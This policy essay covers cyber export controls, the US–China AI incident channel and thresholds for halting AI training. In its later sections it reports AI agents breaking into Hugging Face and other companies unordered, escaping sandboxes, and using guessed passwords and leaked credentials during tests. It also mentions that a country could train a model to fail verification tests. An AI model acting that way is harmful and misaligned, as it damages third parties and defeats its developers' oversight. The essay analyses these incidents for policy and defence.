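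The clause on know-how undid much of that by putting the heaviest burden on the most responsible way of reporting a flaw, which is to tell the software's maker privately. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds the flaw in the ferry company's booking software, which a firm in Oslo makes. She writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, and emails the firm an explanation of how it works. The exploit itself needs no export licence, but the explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software and need one. The controls exempt publicly available information, so she could avoid the licence by posting everything online, but criminals would then see it before the firm had a patch.

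The definition also describes ordinary security work. Antivirus programs and some emergency patches change the path of a running program, and testers a company hires to attack its network try to avoid its monitoring tools.

Officials who worked on the controls said they had never meant to restrict legitimate research tools and had tried to exclude them, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. The group still worried about the know-how clause, and rightly, because exporters must obey the text whatever its drafters meant.

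### The US draft of 2015 and the repairs

The European Union put the controls into law at the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule (Federal Register, 2015) that would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada and to send a letter explaining their product's technical capabilities. The department would normally have refused a licence for anything that included or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine.

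The draft drew a "deluge" of comments from companies and campaigners, according to Learn Export Compliance. Many feared it would discourage research around the world and leave the United States less secure. The presumption against zero-day tools was a particular problem for defenders, who need to study working attacks to design protections.

Some of the critics wanted controls on spyware. In joint comments published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), campaigners gave extensive evidence that repressive governments had used exported surveillance tools to abuse human rights. They objected that the draft would also affect important research and testing tools, and recommended ways to narrow it.

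The Commerce Department dropped the draft, and US negotiators went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017, the members agreed that the know-how clause would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, meaning the sharing of information needed to deal with an attack. They also narrowed the clause on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, so that it covered only "command and control".

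The United States published its rule in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule has a broad exception that allows most exports without a licence, but exporters can't use it if they have reason to know that the customer will use the tool on systems without the owners' permission. The exception also excludes most government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

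| Rule | The Boston researcher emails the Oslo firm | A company sells spyware to a foreign secret police force |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar text of 2013 | May need a licence | Needs a licence |
| US draft of 2015 | May need a licence | Needs a licence, with refusal likely if the product includes zero-days |
| Wassenaar text of 2017 | No licence | Needs a licence |
| US rule of 2021 | No licence | Needs a licence |

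The 2021 rule achieves what the drafters wanted in 2013. It still starts with a technical description of the tool, but the restrictions then depend on who the customer is and what they will do with the tool.

### Did harmful sales fall?

The controls gave governments a way to act against individual sellers. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, so the company had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was by then insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

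Those cases show that sellers of listed products can face legal trouble, but not how many sales the controls prevented. Older rules could also restrict some sales. Access Now cites a statement that Britain was already controlling exports by Gamma, the company behind FinFisher, before Wassenaar listed intrusion software.

The market as a whole kept growing, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (2025). Freedom House, which monitors political rights, has identified 48 governments that target exiles and refugees abroad to silence dissent, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware. Repressive governments could therefore still find sellers, though the controls may have slowed the market's growth. An Israeli company such as NSO Group needed permission only from Israel, whose government follows the Wassenaar lists voluntarily and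 makes its own decisions about customers.

### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at Lancaster House in London. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware and hacking services for hire. Wassenaar members had tried to control sellers' exports, and the Pall Mall Process also asks governments to buy such tools more responsibly.

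Participants at a second conference, in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025, produced a code of practice for states. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes it as "voluntary and non-binding". The code's four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Its recommendations include banning vendors that behave illegally, according to CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses*.

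According to the French foreign ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), 45 states and international organisations attended the conference. Only 21 governments backed the code at first, including Britain, France, Japan and Italy. The United States did not, although the State Department said later that month that it would join. Belgium had signed by October 2025, and Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* counts 25 signatories. China, Russia and Israel have not signed.

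The companies that matter most were also missing. The Record reported from Paris that the companies that took part, such as NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales, don't sell the kind of intrusion services that governments use against exiles. Participants told the outlet they couldn't agree on how the code would change what companies do. Britain and France have since opened a private consultation on good practice for organisations in and around the market, according to the UK government.

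The Pall Mall code of practice leaves security services a great deal of freedom. The UK government (2025) describes it as guidance for states in their roles as regulators, customers and "responsible users" of hacking tools, which implies that police and intelligence agencies will keep buying them. The code covers only commercial products, so it doesn't apply to exploits that NSA engineers write themselves, and governments can follow it without giving up their zero-day stockpiles.

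Mythos would be difficult to classify under the Pall Mall code. Anthropic is a commercial company, and the NSA reportedly uses its model to break into foreign networks, but other customers use the same model to write ordinary software. A government that wanted to follow the code would have to decide whether buying access to Mythos counts as buying a hacking tool.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

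Neither arrangement puts the United States and China under a common rule. The two governments began a separate dialogue on AI on 20 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session as part of trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry confirmed the session four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

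On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China described the agreement in similar terms.

The US-China dialogue covers cyberattacks, but neither side has announced any limit on cyber capability. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wants the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and "cyber non-state actors." Asked about the attack on Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's management and left the decision to halt with AI companies, saying, "They can slow down anytime they want to."

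The public documents on the incident channel also don't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Two experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

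In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's condition but probably not Chan's.

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government could have denied responsibility in good faith during those nine days, even though the attack came from an American lab.

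Chinese commentators want more detailed rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the next US-China talks, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define "major risk" and the model behaviour that counts as a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a country that fails to report one. A shared definition of major risk could eventually become a capability threshold, but the proposal doesn't include a halt to training.

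Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. It would also do little to limit hacking. GTG-1002's operators approved each major step of their attacks, so a state could run a similar campaign and still keep a human involved.

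Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments had confirmed another session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

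### What a halt can borrow from export controls

The Wassenaar drafters defined controlled software by what it does, then found that attackers and defenders do many of the same things, so they added exemptions for particular purposes. Such exemptions work for exports because there is a buyer, and the seller often has some idea what the buyer wants the tool for. A model in training has no buyer yet and could later serve any of these purposes. A rule that halts training therefore has to depend on what the model can do or how it behaves in tests, and can't exempt harmless cases based on the customer's purpose.

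Export controls also apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. Under Wassenaar, an American company can build any intrusion tool and use it at home. A halt would stop the company from creating the tool at all, even for its own defence. This is a much heavier restriction, and the objections to the 2015 draft suggest how strongly security companies would resist it.

Even the wording of the Wassenaar control fits AI poorly. It covers software "specially designed or modified" to create intrusion software. Anthropic didn't train Mythos specifically to hack, so the model probably falls outside the control even though it can write an exploit overnight. A smaller model trained only on exploits might fall inside it. The exemption for publicly available software, which protects researchers who publish their work, is a worse problem because it would also exempt any open-weight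 model.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published export controls on the weights of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, exempting models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with it.

The lesson about defenders applies more directly. The officials who wrote the 2013 controls wanted to spare researchers, but still took four years to fix the text. At the rate AISI measured in February 2026, models' cyber time horizons would double about ten times in four years. Changing a treaty only by consensus would be too slow to correct a threshold, so the treaty's members would have to give a technical body the power to amend the threshold.

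Defenders can also lose access to a tool that already exists. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using the models against the July attack. They used an open model from China instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A training halt wouldn't have caused that problem, but tighter restrictions on existing models might. A law that combined the two would need to give attack victims a quick way to get full access.

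A country that stays out of the agreement can do more damage to a training halt than to spyware controls. If Israel refuses to restrict spyware, its companies can win customers that Italian companies have to turn down, but each sale Italy blocks still makes one product harder to get. If a single country ignores a halt, trains a better model and publishes the weights, attackers anywhere can use it. However, very few countries can train a frontier model, so a halt needs fewer members than a spyware agreement.

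Countries without frontier laboratories may still object. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them major Western democracies. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A halt would leave the countries that already have powerful models with a lasting advantage, unless they shared the benefits or gave others access for defence.

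### How rivals could check on each other

Nobody verifies compliance with the Wassenaar controls or the Pall Mall code. Software exports would be very hard to verify, since a seller can send spyware as a file. Large training runs are easier to detect, but a satellite image of a busy data centre doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to show that each record matched a training run it had declared. If a secret run uses a share *s* of all the registered chips, and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one chip from the run is:

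1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The shares in this table are invented, and the calculation assumes that checking any chip from the secret run exposes it.

| Share of chips in the secret run | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

Large runs would be fairly easy to catch. Small runs would be harder to catch, and reinforcement learning can use less computation than pretraining. Inspectors would also miss any chips that a government had kept off the register, so they would need reliable records from the chip factories.

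This method measures how much a country trains, which is enough for a limit on computation such as MIRI's. A cyber trigger also requires someone to test what the model can do. If American testers evaluated a Chinese model on its full range of skills, they could learn which attacks it was good at and might see zero-days that Chinese intelligence wanted to keep secret. China would also object to sending a model to a foreign laboratory, where someone could copy the weights.

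The two countries could instead agree on a cyber range and each run their own model on it, letting the other's inspectors see only how many steps the model completed. That would reveal less, but the country running the test could train its model to fail, or give it too few tokens to succeed. Agreeing on common tests is a sensible place to start. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue will include an exchange of testing methods, although sharing a method doesn't oblige either country to show its results.

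Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system, according to Roytburg. Biological weapons are easier to start with because most countries have already renounced them by treaty. No comparable treaty bans states from breaking into each other's networks, and both the United States and China do it routinely.

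## Which capability should trigger a halt

The main candidates for a cyber trigger are novice uplift, expert-level discovery and autonomous attack. People who agree on the capability can still disagree about the response, because a developer can stop training a dangerous model or only limit who uses it.

### Novice uplift

The case for using novice uplift as a trigger rests on how many more people could become attackers. Few people can break into a well-run network, but many more might try to rob a ferry company if a model showed them how. As an invented example, if 100,000 unskilled people each caused $30,000 of damage a year with a model's help, the total would be $3 billion, as much as a thousand attacks that each cost a ferry company $3 million. A rule that counts losses per incident, like California's SB 53, would miss these attacks because none would look like a catastrophe on its own.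 The Frontier Model Forum says its members haven't settled how to compare the combined damage from many novices with one attacker's ability to cause a disaster.

The usual objection is that search engines and free hacking tools already help novices. If the same people would have caused $25,000 of damage each without the model, the model adds $500 million of damage rather than $3 billion. Nobody has measured what share of the damage real attackers cause is due to a model.

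A more serious problem for a halt is that novices don't need the best model. Attackers who used the hacking tool ARTEX mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models, and anyone who has downloaded those could keep using them after a halt. Novices are also the easiest attackers for a company to keep out of a closed model by vetting customers and filtering requests, at least until someone more skilled publishes a way around the filters.

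A rule about novices also leaves out the people who could do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that company thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't address skilled, well-funded groups. It suggests that such groups may gain less from the models at first but could still cause great harm.

### Expert-level discovery

A ferry company that patches promptly and watches its network is safe from most criminals, but not from someone who can find new flaws in its software. Few people have that skill, and their scarcity protects everyone else. A model with the skill removes this protection, because its owner can run as many copies as they can pay for. Anthropic's thousand runs of Mythos on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

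This condition is also easier to test than the Beijing clause, because a tester only has to check whether an exploit takes control of a machine.

The main objection to using offensive cyber capability as a trigger is that defenders need the same skill. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to fix Firefox. The objection is strongest against a threshold low enough to stop training before any model with that skill exists.

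Meta has tried to define the skill more precisely. One scenario in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts an average of a month or more to find. This gives testers a numerical threshold, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire uses only the word "dramatically".

But the number would be hard to check, because timing four-person teams on 20 flaws for a month each would take more than six years of expert work. If the flaws were real, the tester would also have to leave them unpatched while the teams searched. Planted flaws would avoid this, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A company would probably ask experts to estimate the time instead.

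### Autonomous attack

Human attackers sleep, make mistakes and can work on only a few targets at once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fully autonomous system could attack many targets continuously. Autonomy also matters when no criminal is involved, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

A rule that applies only to full autonomy may take effect too late. In one example from the GTG-1002 campaign, an operator took at most ten minutes to approve an attack that Claude had prepared. At ten minutes each, one person could approve 48 attacks in an eight-hour day. Most of the increase in scale therefore comes before full autonomy, and the rule would miss it. A spy could also stay below the threshold indefinitely by approving each attack manually.

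Testing one agent at a time can delay detection further. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities. Newman and colleagues, who work on AI security at or with the University of California, Berkeley, recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety.

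Google already has a margin, an "alert threshold" meant to warn the company before a model reaches the dangerous level. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the cyber alert threshold in 2025. Google thought a later version might reach the dangerous level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. It released the model anyway, so the warning gave Google time to prepare but did not lead to a halt.

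A rule about autonomy would work better if it also covered attacks in which a person only approves the main steps. GTG-1002 would then have come close to the threshold in September 2025, and might have crossed it. But such a rule could also have stopped training before Mythos existed, which would have left defenders worse off.

### What Google, Meta and Anthropic would do

None of these three companies promises to stop training because of hacking ability alone.

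Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a broad version of uplift. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold doesn't require autonomy, zero-days or novice attackers. Google measures the harm against a world without generative AI, so older AI models don't raise the baseline.

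If a model reaches this level, Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, but not for "internal deployment or further development". Google uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its judgment of whether the safeguards are good enough also depends on what other public models can do, which changes over time.

Google's only cyber condition on further development concerns the security of the model's weights. It recommends protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, but not the higher levels it recommends for models that speed up or automate AI research. Google recognises that states might want to steal a model with strong hacking skills, but expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage.

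Google can also accept weaker security if it matches what other companies use for similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every company simply matched the others, they could all keep weak security and carry on training. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, finds the framework improved but still dependent on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

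Meta has three cyber conditions. Cyber 1 covers cheaper attacks on networks with typical security, Cyber 2 covers automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days, and Cyber 3 covers fraud and extortion on a large scale. All three refer to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. An earlier version of Cyber 1 described a corporate network protected by best practices, so the new wording includes easier targets.

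Meta's response depends on whether the danger comes from releasing a model or from continuing to develop it. Meta rates a model "High" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the scenarios, and must then add safeguards before release. It rates a model "Critical" if continued development could contribute to a scenario, or if release would make one possible for the first time and Meta can't reduce that risk. Two models with the same hacking skill could therefore get different ratings.

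In an earlier version of its rules, Meta promised to "stop development" at the Critical level if it couldn't reduce the risk. The current version labels that level "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue only after it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This still amounts to a halt if the safeguards aren't ready, and it is stricter than OpenAI's clause, which may only require OpenAI to specify the safeguards. But Meta's chief AI officer and a director who reports to that officer decide each model's rating.

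The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, has no cyber threshold. Its table of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. In February, the Frontier Model Forum still listed an Anthropic threshold for sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks.

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. The company argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

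Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and neither depends on hacking ability. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic's own are weaker. The first will seldom apply if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

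Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It used that freedom to restrict Mythos and later to delay its next pretraining run, although its rules did not require either step in response to a cyber capability. A company's written thresholds are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, at least while its leaders are willing to act when the thresholds don't require it.

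### Testing the conditions on the cases

The table applies four conditions to five cases. "Disputed" means the wording or the published evidence supports both answers. The Meta column uses Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 because none of the cases is mainly about fraud.

| Case | Beijing red line | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Meta Cyber 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day finds of 2025 | Not met: the systems found flaws but didn't run whole attacks | Disputed: XBOW's system found flaws automatically, but staff checked its reports | Not met: few exploits for hardened systems | Not met: no reliable exploits for popular software |
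| GTG-1002 | Disputed: people approved the main steps, and the losses are unknown | Disputed: Claude did most of the work, but not all | Not met: people directed the attacks, with no known zero-days | Disputed: break-ins took less labour, but the losses are unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Disputed: it took over a weakly defended simulation in 3 of 10 attempts | Met: it found and exploited zero-days on request | Disputed: it exploited many systems, but nobody rated it under OpenAI's rule | Met (Cyber 2): it exploited serious flaws that experts had missed |
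| Hugging Face attack | Disputed: nobody ordered it, but the losses are unknown | Met: OpenAI had rated one of the models High | Disputed: the agents broke into real systems, but used leaked keys and worked in a large group | Disputed: the break-in was real, but nobody reported a large loss |
| GPT-6 Astra | Met: it took over a harder simulation in every completed run | Met: OpenAI rates it above High | Met: this is OpenAI's own rating, based on published tests of few systems | Met (Cyber 2): it combined new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system |

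Some of these entries depend on assumptions. Astra meets the Beijing red line only if taking over a real company's network in the same way would cause serious losses. That seems likely, but no cyber range can measure it. The two "Met" entries under Cyber 2 assume that attackers could use the flaws to cause heavy losses and that human teams would have needed a month to find them, though nobody has timed such teams.

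Losses cause most of the disputes in the Beijing and Meta columns. A company that discovers a break-in can usually list the servers involved long before it can put a price on the damage, and victims of espionage may never be able to price it, so a regulator who had to wait for that figure couldn't act quickly. Conditions based on what the model did, such as escaping a sandbox or taking control of a server, would be easier to apply in time.

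Anthropic reported in April that Mythos could exploit every major operating system and browser. The evidence OpenAI has published for Astra, which it rated Critical, covers far fewer products, so OpenAI would have had trouble justifying a lower rating for Mythos under its own rule. A single rule for all developers might then have required a halt almost five months before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

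The choice of condition could have changed the date of a halt by about a year. A rule about novice uplift might have stopped training in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that an apparently unskilled person had used Claude to make ransomware for sale. A rule based on OpenAI's High threshold would have applied to Mythos by April 2026 at the latest, and one based on its Critical threshold would clearly have applied to Astra in September. Mozilla's work with Mythos came between the first and last of these dates, so the earliest halt would also have deprived defenders of the most help.

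### Stopping training or restricting access

Agreeing on a threshold doesn't settle what should happen when a model crosses it. The answer depends on how the model could cause harm.

Misuse by customers is the weakest reason to stop training. They can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so a developer can prevent misuse by withholding the model, vetting users or filtering requests. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve. Newman and colleagues want companies to be ready to withhold a model, but don't ask for a halt to training.

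Restrictions can fail, since filters let some attacks through and a company under commercial pressure may release a model too early. A halt would prevent both problems because there would be no better model to sell. But if the worry is that a company will give in to pressure, giving an outside body the power to block the release would solve that problem and would give up less than a halt, because defenders could still use the model under supervision.

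Theft is a stronger reason to halt training, because customer checks don't stop a thief. A halt gives the company time to improve its security before it trains a model more worth stealing. During its delay, Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Very strict security can also halt development. Meta points out that the measures a Critical model may need, such as tightly limiting who can reach the weights, are "functionally incompatible" with active development, because a development team has to work with the model. A law requiring such security could therefore stop the work without mentioning training. The company could resume by building a development system that is both secure and usable.

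An open release can't be undone, but a ban on publishing dangerous weights would be enough to prevent it. The developer could keep training and offer the model through its own servers. Halting training at American companies with closed models would do little to prevent open releases, since the open-weight model that completed AISI's simulated network attack came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A ban would need to cover companies that publish weights, wherever they are.

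Attacks during training and testing are the strongest reason to stop, because restrictions on customers don't prevent them. The break-in at Hugging Face wasn't the only one. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says Meta was the third major developer to report that its agents had "gone rogue". An outside testing company had mistakenly given Meta's model Muse access to the internet.

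Google reported in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a cyber test. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Neither method required expert-level vulnerability discovery, so a rule that halted training only when a model found zero-days would have allowed these tests to continue. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases.

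OpenAI had anticipated this danger at its High level in 2025, warning that a model able to act for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI required safeguards for large-scale internal use of such a model, but no halt. It isn't clear whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts as large-scale use.

These attacks don't justify stopping every kind of training. A model has no tools during pretraining, so a developer could stop only reinforcement learning and tests until it had repaired the sandbox and found out why the model attacked. A longer halt would make sense if the developer couldn't find the cause, or if the model kept breaking out of repaired sandboxes.

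A cyber threshold therefore justifies different responses to different dangers. For misuse and open release, controlling access is usually enough. For theft, the developer should secure the weights before it trains a more capable model. For attacks during training, the developer should stop the dangerous activity even if the model is well below Critical.

### Who decided, what stopped and for how long

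The discoveries of 2025 and GTG-1002 did not lead to a halt in training. Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 by banning accounts. In 2026, companies and one government department took stronger action.

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | General access | No fixed period |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access, after which Anthropic shut off all customers | 18 days |
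| Response to the Hugging Face attack, summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Response to an escape, September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Training delay, November | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks |

The cases differ most in who decided. The only government decision in the table concerned access, and officials made it within days of a warning about Fable's safeguards. Whenever training stopped, the company that owned the model decided both to stop and when to resume. Newman and colleagues object to this arrangement in general, and point out that food and drug makers aren't allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety.

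Anthropic's stop was the longest and most voluntary, while OpenAI resumed after 11 days even though a model had escaped. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because it interrupted work already under way and Anthropic postponed work that hadn't started. Interrupting a run leaves expensive chips idle unless the company can quickly find another use for them.

The length of a stop should depend on its purpose. A company may be able to repair a sandbox in days and improve the protection of its weights in weeks or months. Giving defenders time to patch takes much longer. At the rate maintainers were fixing the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported in 2026, they would clear about 3% of the backlog in six weeks. None of these stops could have given defenders much of a head start, even if every developer had joined.

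Companies also choose shorter waits for themselves than they would accept in law. According to Scripps News, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei has asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable. He may think a long wait is practical only if competitors have to wait too, which would also explain why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone.
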